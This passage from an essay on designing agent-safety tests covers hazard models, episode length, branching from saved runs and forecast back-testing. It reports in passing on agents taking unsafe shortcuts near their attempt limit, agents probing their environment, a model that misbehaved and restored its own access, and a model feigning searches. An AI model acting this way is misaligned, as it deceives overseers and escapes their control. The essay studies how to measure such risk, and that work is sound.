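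Suppose the unsafe hazard is 0.001 at every attempt except the last, when the agent becomes desperate and the hazard rises to 0.05, and that nothing else ends the run. With a limit of 10 attempts, the risk is about 6 percent. Compounding that over ten blocks gives a forecast of 45 percent for a limit of 100, but the true risk is 14 percent because the run still has only one last attempt. If the tests hide the limit but the deployed agent is told its limit, the forecast is too low instead. The tests would show a 1 percent risk in 10 attempts, which compounds to about 10 percent for 100.

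Bouke also writes that raising the limit never lowers the risk. That is true if the hazards stay the same, but an agent that takes unsafe shortcuts only when it is running out of attempts could be safer with a higher limit.

Some models behave differently when they know they have reached the end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had models play 10-round games in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other, and told them the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. Exploiting an opponent in a game is not an unsafe action, but a forecaster who used Gemini's behaviour in round 10 to predict a 100-round game would probably be wrong about most rounds.

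Telling an agent its budget doesn't always have a clear effect. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared telling a small open coding model its token limit with adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Under a limit that allowed about two attempts, the model's success rate was 2.8 percentage points lower when it was told the limit, with an interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The experiment didn't measure safety, and two attempts leave little room for behaviour to change. But *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that search agents shown their remaining budget used different strategies when it was low.

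Any such change may also come late. In *BAGEN* (2026), models that had used 60 percent of their budget on runs that eventually failed still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70 percent of the time. Testers can reduce the problem by telling the test agent as much about its limit as the deployed agent will know, but some of the problem remains if the two limits differ.

### What published evaluations record

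Two evaluations could both report 10 percent unsafe runs, 30 percent successes and 60 percent failures, yet imply different risks at a higher limit. If the agents in the failed runs stopped safely, a higher limit adds no risk because those runs are over. If they ran out of budget, they would have continued, and with constant hazards and no other endings, the risk would approach 10/40, or 25 percent, as the limit rose. Counting both safe stops and exhausted budgets as "failure" hides this difference. *ScopeBench* (2026) notes that when an agent can complete a task only by leaving its approved scope, a pass proves a violation, but a failure doesn't show whether the agent kept to the rules.

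Most evaluations have this problem. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026:

| Information needed | Evaluations that clearly provide it |
|---|---|
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Running out of budget, separate from failure | 10 |
| Blocked attempts, separate from successful ones | 11 |
| Whether the agent knows its budget | 10 |
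| Full records of every step | 20 |

Bouke classifies 79 evaluations as grouping runs that ran out of budget with runs that failed, though some of these don't mention the distinction. Only 20 evaluations record both safe stopping and violations as full outcomes. None published every field needed to estimate the model. The closest was a study of reasoning effort that released 840 runs and separated blocked attempts from successful ones, but didn't record safe stopping.

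The exact counts are less certain than the overall result. When a second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations, the two readers agreed only 73 to 77 percent of the time on whether an evaluation distinguished blocked attempts, distinguished running out of budget, or released its step records. But no evaluation met all the conditions, even when every doubtful answer was resolved in its favour.

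Newer work distinguishes more of the ways a run can end. Chen and colleagues separate runs that reached a limit from those the agent chose to end, and *BARC-Bench* (2026) scores safe completion, deferral to the user and unsafe action separately. To estimate hazards from these outcomes, a forecaster also needs to know at which attempt each one occurred.

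## A few long episodes or many short ones

A test budget of 1,000 agent-hours allows 1,000 one-hour episodes, 100 ten-hour episodes or 10 hundred-hour episodes. If testers know that the hazard is constant, the choice makes no difference. But they normally have to estimate how the hazard changes during an episode from the same data, and then episode length can matter more than any other design choice.

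### Three ways to spend 1,000 hours

Suppose that in the running example the hazard really is constant at 0.01 per hour, so k is 1, but the testers don't know this. Each design should produce about 10 unsafe actions, so the designs differ only in the length ratio R. The standard error of a Weibull forecast, √[(1 + k²(ln R)²)/d], gives these results:

| Design | R | Standard error of ln H(100) | Factor each way | 95% interval for the 100-hour risk |
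|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes of 1 hour | 100 | 1.49 | 18.6 | 5% to nearly 100% |
| 100 episodes of 10 hours | 10 | 0.79 | 4.7 | 19% to 99% |
| 10 episodes of 100 hours | 1 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 42% to 84% |

The interval in the last row is the same as testers would get from one-hour episodes if they knew that k was 1. With full-length episodes they don't extrapolate, so not knowing k doesn't widen the interval.

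As an approximation, these figures count every unsafe action, not just the first in each run, and assume that the run continues afterwards with its hazard unchanged. H(t) is then the average number of unsafe actions by time t, and the chance of at least one is still 1 − exp(−H(t)). If the testers count only the first unsafe action in each run, ten 100-hour runs give about 6.3 on average instead of 10, and the factor in the last row rises from 1.9 to about 2.2. The other two rows hardly change.

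Repeated events may also cluster within agents. In Jiang and Colditz's experiment, the agents that probed their environment at all did so in almost nine tasks each. Nine events from one agent provide much less evidence about the next agent than nine events from nine agents, so testers who let runs continue should still record which event came first.

The formula also assumes a large sample, so it may be inaccurate with only 10 events. In their course notes, Meeker, Escobar and Freels (2017) recommend checking such approximations by simulating the planned test with "planning values", the engineers' best guesses at the parameters. Their example is a 1,000-hour test of electrical insulation in which 20 percent of specimens are expected to fail. Estimating the Weibull shape to within a factor of 1.5 takes 111 specimens, or about 22 failures. The approximation used here, a standard error of k/√d,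 gives 23 failures.

### The best length for a given shape

The comparison extends to any k. An episode of length L contains H(L) unsafe actions on average, which is proportional to Lᵏ, and a budget of B hours pays for B/L episodes. The expected number of unsafe actions is therefore proportional to Lᵏ⁻¹, and the variance of the forecast follows

variance of ln H(T) ∝ L¹⁻ᵏ × [1 + k²(ln(T/L))²].

The factor in brackets is the penalty for extrapolating, and it always shrinks as episodes get longer. L¹⁻ᵏ reflects the number of unsafe actions. Longer episodes produce more unsafe actions per hour if k is above 1 and the same number if k is exactly 1, so full-length episodes are best whenever k is 1 or more.

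If k is below 1, the late hours of an episode are quieter than the early ones, so longer episodes mean less extrapolation but fewer events. Writing x for ln(T/L) and setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

x = [k − √(2k − 1)] / [k(1 − k)].

At k = 0.7, x is 0.32 and the best length is 0.72 T, or 72 hours for a 100-hour run. At k = 0.6, the best length is 0.53 T. Below k = 0.5, the square root has no real value. At k = 0.5 or below, the variance keeps falling as episodes get shorter, so the shortest episodes are best.

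The next table gives the uncertainty factor in each direction for a budget of 1,000 hours. Every row assumes that about 1 percent of one-hour episodes are unsafe.

| True k | 1-hour episodes | 10-hour episodes | 100-hour episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 1.3 | 43 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

Testers have to choose an episode length before they know k, and wrongly choosing short episodes can be a much worse mistake than wrongly choosing long ones. If k is 0.5, 100-hour episodes give a factor of 7.1, whereas one-hour episodes would give 4.7. (The 7.1 is rough, because the ten long runs would contain only one unsafe action on average.) If k is 1.3, one-hour episodes give a factor of 43, whereas 100-hour episodes would give 1.4. The exact optimum isn't worth pursuing, because cutting episodes from 100 to 72 hours at k = 0.7 improves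 the factor by less than 0.1.

For k between 0.5 and 1, however, very short episodes become best again at extreme length ratios, because a power of L outgrows the square of a logarithm. At k = 0.7 this takes a ratio of about 15 million, which for a 100-hour run means episodes of a fortieth of a second. At k = 0.6 it takes about 5,300, or episodes of about a minute, and at k = 0.55 about 300, or 20 minutes. The first length is absurdly short, and the other two results are doubtful because a falling Weibull hazard is infinite at time zero. Under the model, unsafe actions are therefore concentrated in an episode's opening moments, when a real agent is still reading its instructions.

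The case for short episodes at low k has the same weakness in a milder form, since it depends on one curve holding from the first minutes to hour 100. Full-length episodes need no curve, because the testers can divide the number of unsafe actions by the number of runs. Stopping early also caused most of the error in Zelen and Dannemiller's 28-item test.

In the earlier example, the agent's hazard rises from 0.004 to 0.04 per hour when its context fills up at hour 8. A hundred ten-hour episodes include 200 hours after that point, in which testers should see about 8 unsafe actions if the hazard has risen and fewer than one if it hasn't. Testers who know when compaction happens should run at least some episodes past it, whatever value of k they expect.

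Episodes longer than the deployment run bring little further benefit, as an engineering example shows. *Planning Life Tests* (Rao, 2025) describes a test of mechanical seals to estimate the time by which 5 percent will fail, expected to be about 3,000 hours. With an assumed shape parameter of 1.4, testing 45 seals for 4,000 hours gives an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 2 each way at 90 percent confidence. Stopping at 3,000 hours raises the factor to 2.19. By Rao's formula, testing 58 seals would bring it back to 2, for a total of 174,000 seal-hours instead of 180,000. Once the test reaches the time of interest, running it longer and adding more seals are therefore nearly interchangeable. Rao warns that if the test stops at 2,000 hours or earlier, more seals could still produce the same calculated precision, but the estimate would be an extrapolation, sensitive to the assumed distribution.

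### Planning for a clean record

Many test plans require that no episode contain an unsafe action. Suppose testers want to show, with confidence C, that H(T) is no higher than some limit η. If H(T) were exactly η, each episode would have a cumulative hazard of η(L/T)ᵏ, and n episodes would all be clean with probability exp(−nη(L/T)ᵏ). Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the total testing time:

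nL = [ln(1/(1 − C))/η] × Tᵏ × L¹⁻ᵏ.

The formula matches an example in *Building on Reliability* (Luko and Neubauer, 2021), an article in the magazine of the standards organisation ASTM. Showing with 90 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of units survive 1,000 cycles takes 22 units tested for 1,000 cycles each without a failure. If the shape k is 2 and each unit runs for 2,000 cycles, 6 units are enough. In the formula, doubling L at k = 2 divides the number of units by four, from 21.9 to 5.5 before rounding, and halves the total testing time.

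ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) gives a similar example with one failure allowed and a shape of 1.5. Replacing 38 units tested for 990 minutes each with 3 units tested for 6,210 minutes each cuts the maximum total test time from 37,612 to 18,632 minutes. Samaniego and Chong find a comparable reduction in a test that runs items to failure. To tell a mean life of 1,000 hours from one of 500, testers need 15 items if the hazard is constant and 4 if they know the shape is 2.

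For an agent, suppose the aim is to bring the 95 percent limit on the 100-hour risk down to 1 percent. The clean agent-hours required are:

| Assumed k | 1-hour episodes | 10-hour episodes | 100-hour episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.3 | 119,000 | 59,000 | 30,000 |

The choice between short and long episodes now switches at k = 1 instead of 0.5, because the testers assume k and so attach no error to it. At an assumed k of 0.7, one-hour episodes appear to save three-quarters of the budget, but that saving comes entirely from the assumption. The last column is about 300 full-length runs whatever the shape.

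Kwon derives what happens to the stated confidence when the assumed shape is wrong. If the plan assumes a shape k₀ and the true shape is k, the real confidence is

1 − (1 − C)^(R^(k₀ − k)).

If a plan is designed to give 95 percent confidence assuming k₀ = 1, but the true k is 1.3, then one-hour episodes give an actual confidence of 53 percent for a 100-hour run. Ten-hour episodes give 78 percent, and full-length episodes give the intended 95 percent.

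When tests are shorter than the required life, as agent tests usually are, a rising hazard is a more cautious assumption than a constant one under Kwon's rule for choosing a shape. In the ASTM guide's table, a plan with tests half as long as the required life and one failure allowed needs 75 units at shape 1 (a constant hazard), 148 at shape 2 and 296 at shape 3. Engineering practice can therefore mislead here, because ASTM describes a constant hazard as the conservative assumption for validating a product, on the grounds that it requires more testing than a rising hazard would.

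With the actual budget of 1,000 hours, a thousand clean one-hour episodes limit the 100-hour risk to 7 percent if k = 0.7 and to 70 percent if k = 1.3. A hundred clean ten-hour episodes narrow that range to 14 to 45 percent, and ten clean 100-hour runs give a limit of 26 percent for any k.

Test plans that allow no failures are also hard to pass. ASTM calculates that, under a constant hazard, a plan to show a mean life of 1,000 hours at 95 percent confidence would pass a product that just meets the requirement only 5 percent of the time. A product needs a true mean of about 4,330 hours to have an even chance of passing. By the same arithmetic, an agent has an even chance of completing 299 full-length runs without an unsafe action only if its risk per run is about 0.23 percent, less than a quarter of the 1 percent limit the test is meant to establish. A good product is more likely to pass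 a plan that allows one failure. In ASTM's example with five units, a product with a true mean of 2,840 hours has an even chance of passing such a plan, but the plan requires up to 78 percent more testing. Testers should set the number of permitted failures before they start, because raising it after the first unsafe action would make the stated confidence false.

### More scenarios or longer episodes

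The analysis so far has assumed that every episode has the same hazard, which favours long episodes. But ten 100-hour runs can cover at most ten scenarios. If a tenth of scenarios carry all the risk, as in the two-group mixture described earlier, ten scenarios drawn at random have a 35 percent chance of including no risky ones. The testers would then see no unsafe actions in 1,000 hours. With 100 scenarios, the chance of including no risky ones is about 0.003 percent.

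This adds a term to the variance. Let v be the coefficient of variation of the hazard across scenarios, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The average hazard of n randomly chosen scenarios has a relative variance of v²/n, so this is approximately the amount to add to the variance of ln H(100). In the two-group mixture v is 3, which makes the extra term 9/n if each episode uses a new scenario:

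| Design | Standard error, same hazard everywhere | Standard error, v = 3 | Factor each way, v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes of 1 hour | 1.49 | 1.49 | 18.7 |
| 100 episodes of 10 hours | 0.79 | 0.85 | 5.3 |
| 10 episodes of 100 hours | 0.32 | 1.00 | 7.1 |

The middle design is now the best of the three. If episodes can be any length, the factor at k = 1 is smallest, at 4.1, with 36 episodes of about 28 hours each. The best length depends on how much scenarios differ and how rare unsafe actions are, but not on the budget, because doubling the budget halves every part of the variance. If v were 1 instead of 3, the best length would be about 70 hours. If v stayed at 3 but the hazard were ten times lower, it would be about 72 hours, because the shortage of events would then matter more than the shortage of scenarios.

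These figures are for H(100) averaged over scenarios, which is the expected number of unsafe actions per run. When scenarios differ this much, the chance of at least one unsafe action in a run that stays in a single scenario is lower than 1 − exp(−H(100)) calculated from that average. With only ten scenarios, the term 9/n describes a very lopsided distribution, in which the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

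Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach a similar conclusion about measuring accuracy. With n tasks and a total of B trials, the variance of an agent's average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B,

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between repeated trials of the same task. For a fixed B only the number of tasks matters, so testers should use as many tasks as possible and run each one fewer times. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 trials each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 tasks with 40 trials each.

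That example assumes that σ_b² is five times σ_w², which Mustahsan and colleagues call typical. Their own measurements on two benchmarks imply ratios between about 0.4 and 3.4. The advice still holds, since even at the lowest ratio the reduction is about 61 percent. But all their trials use the same resources, so adding tasks only reduces the number of repetitions. In the present problem, adding scenarios also shortens the episodes, so the best design is a compromise rather than the largest possible number of scenarios.

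Even a long test can predict poorly if it covers only one set of conditions. Ye, Hong and Xie (2013), in *How do heterogeneities in operating environments affect field failure predictions*, study a household appliance whose maker tested 10 units for wear in the laboratory. The maker then tracked 4,708 units in customers' homes, and 93 of them failed from wear. A Weibull curve fitted the laboratory data well but not the field data. Customers used the appliance in different ways and places, so lifetimes varied more in the field than in the laboratory. The paper models these differences with a gamma frailty, a random multiplier on each unit's failure rate.

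Their method uses the laboratory data to determine the Weibull curve for a unit under fixed conditions, and the field data to determine how much conditions vary. The shape parameter should be the same in both, which provides a check on the model. Testers of agents could divide their budget similarly, using long runs to learn how the hazard changes within a scenario and many shorter ones to learn how much it differs between scenarios.

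### When long episodes cost more per hour

An hour late in a long episode may cost more than an hour near the start, because at every turn the software sends the model the whole record of the run so far plus the latest result. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), some providers set separate prices for new input, output, writing to the cache and reading from it. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut costs by 41 to 80 percent across more than 500 research sessions with models from three companies.

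Caching does not entirely stop cost from growing faster than the number of turns. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) recalculated the cost of 600 recorded coding runs under nearly perfect caching and found that it grew in proportion to the number of turns raised to the power 1.23. The shortest tenth of runs had a median of 36 turns and the longest tenth had a median of 168, and the median cost was seven times as high in the longest tenth.

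If turns come at a steady rate and that exponent holds at greater lengths, a 100-hour episode costs as much as 288 one-hour episodes. The money for 1,000 one-hour episodes would then buy about 59 episodes of 10 hours, or between three and four of 100 hours. At k = 1 with no variation between scenarios, the uncertainty factors for 1-, 10- and 100-hour episodes become 18.6, 7.6 and 2.9, so the longest episodes are still best. With v = 3, the factors become 18.7, 8.7 and 28, and the 100-hour design drops from second place to last. The best length falls from 28 hours to about 21.

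More generally, if an episode's cost grows as Lᵃ, then Lᵃ⁻ᵏ replaces L¹⁻ᵏ in the variance. If we ignore variation between scenarios, full-length episodes are best when k is at least a, and the shortest are best when k is a/2 or less. With a = 1.23, those thresholds are 1.23 and about 0.62. Without caching or compaction, the cost of rereading would eventually grow as the square of the length, and at a = 2 the shortest episodes would be best even with a constant hazard.

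The exponent of 1.23 is probably a poor guide to a 100-hour run. The typical run in Kumar's four groups had 60 to 134 turns, and the dataset excluded runs that hit their turn limit. Compaction also stops the context from growing indefinitely, so over many hours the cost per turn should level off and the exponent should move back toward 1. Toby Ord's essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* argues more broadly that the well-known graphs of how long a task agents can complete leave out the cost. Testers can measure their own agent's hourly cost with a few pilot runs.

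When runs end early, testing with a high time limit takes less time than the limit suggests. If agents finish their tasks at a rate of 0.04 per hour, a run with a 100-hour limit lasts only about 25 hours on average, so 1,000 hours is enough for around 40 such runs instead of 10. When agents rarely finish, most runs use the full limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) sets 46 long tasks with a limit of 90 minutes, and in 79 percent of the 660 unresolved runs the agent was still working when time ran out. Even on tasks chosen for their length, a test with such a limit misses most of what those agents would have done next.

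Elapsed time can be a tighter constraint than money. Even if testers run all the episodes of a design at once, ten 100-hour episodes take more than four days. If a release decision is due tomorrow, no episode can run longer than 24 hours. About 42 one-day episodes give a factor of 2.9 at k = 1 without variation between scenarios and 4.1 with v = 3. The factor of 4.1 is almost the best that any single episode length can achieve with this budget, so the deadline reduces precision very little when v = 3.

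### Mixing lengths and testing in stages

A plan can also mix episode lengths. One such plan starts 55 episodes in different scenarios, stops 50 of them at hour 10, and lets the other five, chosen at random, continue to hour 100. Each group contributes 500 hours, for a total of 1,000. The table compares this plan's uncertainty factor with those of single-length plans, again for k = 1 and equal hourly costs. The mixed plan's factor assumes that the testers weight the two groups in the best way, which requires a rough idea of v.

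| Plan | Same hazard everywhere | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes of 1 hour | 18.6 | 18.7 |
| 100 episodes of 10 hours | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 36 episodes of 28 hours | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 episodes of 100 hours | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| 50 episodes of 10 hours and 5 of 100 hours | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The mixed plan is close to the best in both columns. It also gives the testers some direct evidence about hours 28 to 100, which the 28-hour plan does not. With only five runs, though, they would miss a late jump confined to a tenth of scenarios more often than not. They can get more late hours from the same scenario by saving the agent's state at hour 10 and restarting from it.

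Mixing very short and very long episodes works less well. With 500 one-hour episodes and five 100-hour episodes, the factor is 2.3 if the hazard is the same everywhere, but 7.7 if v is 3. The one-hour episodes measure the average first-hour hazard over many scenarios, but testers need k to extrapolate that average from one hour to 100, and 10 unsafe actions are too few to estimate k precisely enough.

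Testers can easily combine clean episodes of different lengths if they assume a value of k. Luko and Neubauer give the formula for units tested for unequal times without a failure, in which each unit counts in proportion to its time raised to the power k. A clean 100-hour run counts for as much as 398 clean one-hour episodes at k = 1.3, but 25 at k = 0.7. If 500 one-hour episodes and five 100-hour episodes were all clean, the limit on the 100-hour risk would be 11 percent at k = 0.7, 26 percent at k = 1 and 38 percent at k = 1.3. With 1,000 clean one-hour episodes instead, the limit would range from 7 to 70 percent over the same values of k, so using half the test hours for long runs makes the limit much less dependent on k.

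Testers can also use early results to decide how long later episodes should be. *Bayesian Sequential Design Based on Dual Objectives for Accelerated Life Tests* (2018) proposes this kind of plan for products that engineers test under harsh conditions. Engineers use early runs to estimate all the model's parameters, then use later runs to make the forecast for normal use more precise. They follow this order because the best choice of later runs depends on parameters that nobody knows well at the start.

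When unsafe actions are rare, testers can seldom estimate k, the most important parameter, precisely from a first stage. Suppose they spend 300 of their 1,000 hours on 30 ten-hour episodes. They can expect three unsafe actions, which would give k a standard error of about 0.58. That is too large to distinguish a k of 0.7 from one of 1.3, so the estimate would help them little in choosing the later lengths. The first stage is more useful for measuring things that don't depend on rare events, such as when compaction happens, how often agents finish early and how the hourly cost changes. Any of these could be a good reason to lengthen or shorten the remaining episodes.

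Testers can change the episode length between stages without biasing the hazard estimate, as long as they set each episode's limit before it begins or extend episodes at random. But if they stop testing as soon as the record looks good enough, the usual confidence limit for a clean record no longer holds.

Early results can also guide the choice of scenarios. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of an airline customer-service agent on 70 scenarios. Their method favours scenarios that the agent has already failed or might still fail, especially those where failure would be serious, such as ones involving irreversible actions. With 50 trials, and with failures weighted by seriousness, it found 86 percent of what a tester with perfect foresight could have found. Spreading the trials evenly across scenarios found 25 percent. With 700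 trials, the even spread found 81 percent, so the method's advantage is greatest when only a few trials can be run.

Such a method is worth considering for finding and fixing failures, but it is a poor way to measure a rate. In the 50-trial comparison, it found about 3.5 times as much weighted failure as sampling the scenarios evenly, so a rate read directly from its results would overstate the risk by about that factor. Averaging the rates of individual scenarios, weighted by how common each is in deployment, would remove much of the excess but leave poor estimates for scenarios tried only once or not at all. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that estimating an average can call for the opposite allocation, with more scenarios and fewer trials of each. When the episodes are short, the method also concentrates on scenarios that fail early, so a scenario that becomes dangerous only at hour 50 would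 look like one of the safest.

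## Testing late stages directly and checking forecasts

If a scenario becomes dangerous at hour 50, a test that starts at hour 0 takes 50 hours to reach the danger. If testers have saved the state of a long run at hour 50, including the agent's context and files, they can start there and observe the next hour directly. Statisticians call this delayed entry, because the run was already 50 hours old when observation began. Medical researchers analyze data the same way when patients join a study some years after their diagnosis.

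Suppose a test enters at age a and leaves at age b. The run had no unsafe action before a, so its chance of staying clean until b is

S(b)/S(a) = exp(−[H(b) − H(a)]).

A clean test is therefore evidence about H(b) − H(a), the hazard added between those two ages, and about nothing earlier. In a piecewise model, it adds exposure only to the intervals it covers. Late tests can separate shapes that look the same from the start of a run:

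| Shape k | Unsafe actions in 1,000 one-hour tests from hour 0 | In 1,000 one-hour tests from hour 50 | Risk over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 2 | 22% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 63% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 41 | 98% |

### Branching from saved runs

Someone has to produce the saved states. With a budget of 1,000 hours, testers could run an agent five times for 100 hours and save each run ten times, at hours 5, 15 and so on up to 95. From each save they start ten separate one-hour tests, called branches. The original runs take 500 hours and the 500 branches take another 500. At a constant 0.01 per hour, the plan should produce about 10 unsafe actions, one for every ten hours of age. (This counts repeated unsafe actions. Testers who count only the first would stop each original run there and take no more saves from it, which leaves enough hours for about three more runs.)

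Ten uninterrupted 100-hour runs would take the same total running time and give the same exposure at every age, but from ten histories instead of five. So branching doesn't save time in measuring the average late hazard if the testers must first create the histories. It does let them choose which ages to test most, for example by starting most branches just before the agent's context fills up. Branching is also useful when the saves already exist. If an operator has saves from 1,000 different runs, spread evenly over all ages, 1,000 one-hour branches would determine H(100) to within a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, even if a tenth of scenarios carry all the risk. The best single episode length in the previous section gave a factor of 4.1.

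With five histories drawn from the same mixture of scenarios, there is a 59 percent chance that all five runs are in harmless scenarios, in which case the testers will see no unsafe actions however many branches they add. Even within one scenario, branches of the same run are correlated because they share a past. If the agent wrongly concluded at hour 3 that a backup existed, every later branch starts with that mistake. Testers should therefore calculate the uncertainty by treating each original run, with all its branches, as one unit, although five units are too few to do this well.

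### Which states to save

The hazard at hour 50 is the rate among runs that are still clean at hour 50, so the saves must be a fair sample of those runs. In the two-group mixture, where a tenth of scenarios have a hazard of 0.1 per hour and the rest have none, the hazard among runs still clean at hour 20 is 0.0015. Testers who also branched from runs that had already gone wrong would get 0.01, almost seven times too high. Picking saves because something bad followed would bias the estimate even more. OpenAI replayed some environments in which the long-running model it described in July 2026 had misbehaved, to see whether new safeguards would catch the behaviour before it restored access to the model. This is a sensible way to test safeguards, but it can't show how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI notes that the replays didn't always repeat the behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect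 reconstruction.

Testers who prepare starting states by hand face a related problem. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assumed in their milestone calculation that an agent never does better in deployment than from a prepared state, and they give an example where this fails. Suppose an agent can pass both milestones of a dangerous task in the 10 percent of runs that have some hidden property, and neither milestone in the rest. Testing each milestone in fresh runs gives a pass rate of 10 percent, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 percent for the whole task. The true rate is 10 percent, because any run that passes the first milestone will also pass the second. Testers would have found this if they had tested the second milestone from runs that had actually passed the first.

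Testers may still want more branches from states that look risky. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for partly generated text. It periodically shifts samples toward partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and weights them so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimate. Similarly, if testers start 20 branches from one agent state and 5 from another that is equally common, each branch from the first should count a quarter as much as each branch from the second.

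Restoring a state accurately is also difficult. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes restoring virtual machines to an agent's current state to try several actions side by side, and reports mismatches in 0.97 percent of 237,709 states. That rate is low, but it is about as large as the 1 percent risk in the running example, so testers would need to check whether any unsafe action followed a mismatch. Some mismatches may also go undetected. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which branches simulated robot tasks, warns that replay checks can't certify that the simulator's hidden state is exactly right. For an office agent, the hidden state might include a login session on a remote server or a colleague's unanswered email.

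### Histories the agent did not produce

Writing an agent's history takes far fewer resources than running the agent for 50 hours. The GHOST experiment used constructed conversations to place a safety rule thousands of tokens earlier. But a model may treat a history written by testers differently from one it produced itself.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They inserted text in which the model seemed to have favoured the option it normally rejects. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its earlier text came from someone else, it flagged 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on the method, and none of the genuine text. In 28 percent of trials with an invented earlier answer and 25 percent with invented reasoning,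 it went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. Testers therefore can't assume that an invented history worked just because the model didn't object to it.

Invented histories will make the late hazard look too low if an agent returns to its normal behaviour after reading someone else's mistakes but would have continued its own. The evidence for this in dangerous settings is weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of inserted histories that showed serious misbehaviour, but Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples to compare them with. They also found that software for reloading saved conversations had added hidden formatting tags. The model sometimes cited these tags as a sign that the text was not its own, so even a genuine history can look invented if it is restored carelessly.

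### Back-testing a forecast

A forecaster with a set of long runs can back-test by predicting most of each run using only its beginning, then comparing the prediction with what happened. For example, the forecaster can fit a model to the first 10 hours of a 100-hour run and predict the other 90. This is the same tenfold extrapolation as predicting 1,000 hours from 100.

Suppose a developer has 200 hundred-hour runs, each in its own scenario, and the two-group mixture describes the risk. On average, about 13 runs become unsafe in the first ten hours and 187 remain clean. The forecasts for those 187 would be:

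| Model | Further unsafe runs by hour 100 | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84 | 112 |
| Weibull, fitted k of about 0.8 | 56 | 72 |
| The true mixture | 7 | 30 |

Of the 187 runs, 7 more become unsafe. The score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)], where p is the forecast chance for each run, N is the number of runs and K is the number that become unsafe. It penalises forecasts that gave a low probability to what happened. The constant-hazard model clearly fails. The Weibull model also does badly, but the evidence against it is weaker than the table suggests. It was fitted to only 13 unsafe actions, so its 95 percent interval for the whole run goes from about 12 to 74 percent, and the observed 10 percent is only just outside.

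The forecaster should choose the model and the scoring rule before seeing data from the later hours. A forecaster who picks the best of several models should test it again on runs not used in that choice. If the model fails, the forecaster should not use it for a further tenfold forecast. Passing is some reason to trust the model, but only for the kinds of change that occurred in the first 100 hours. If an agent gains access to live systems at hour 300, a back-test on hundred-hour runs can't show how that affects its behavior.

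Back-testing also needs a lot of data. The example uses 20,000 agent-hours. With ten runs of a hundred hours each, the first ten hours of each run would together contain about one unsafe action, far too few to fit a shape. In practice, the long runs will often come from an older model or from monitored use. Because both parts of the data come from the same runs, this kind of back-test doesn't check the prefix assumption. To check it, the forecaster has to predict the long runs from separate short tests.

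### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published check of safety forecasts against real use mostly covers chat, not long agent runs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI summarises in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They take conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next response, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing hateful content. The share of bad responses is the forecast. After release, the same grading model measures the rate in real conversations.

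Across three releases and 20 categories, forecast and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

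Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Where the production rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

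The gap between 12 and 7 is encouraging, but it rests on only 13 cases, nine of them from releases that the team analysed afterwards. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where its failure rate stayed at zero and so predicted no change. A simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, did better. The simulation beat this method in 11 of 20 categories but not on the average score. Its advantage was clearer in the categories that had changed a lot, where its error was smaller in 8 of 11.

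The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release and revised them after release, before anyone had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected errors in both baselines, which made the simulation look less impressive. Forecasts of long runs would need the same discipline.

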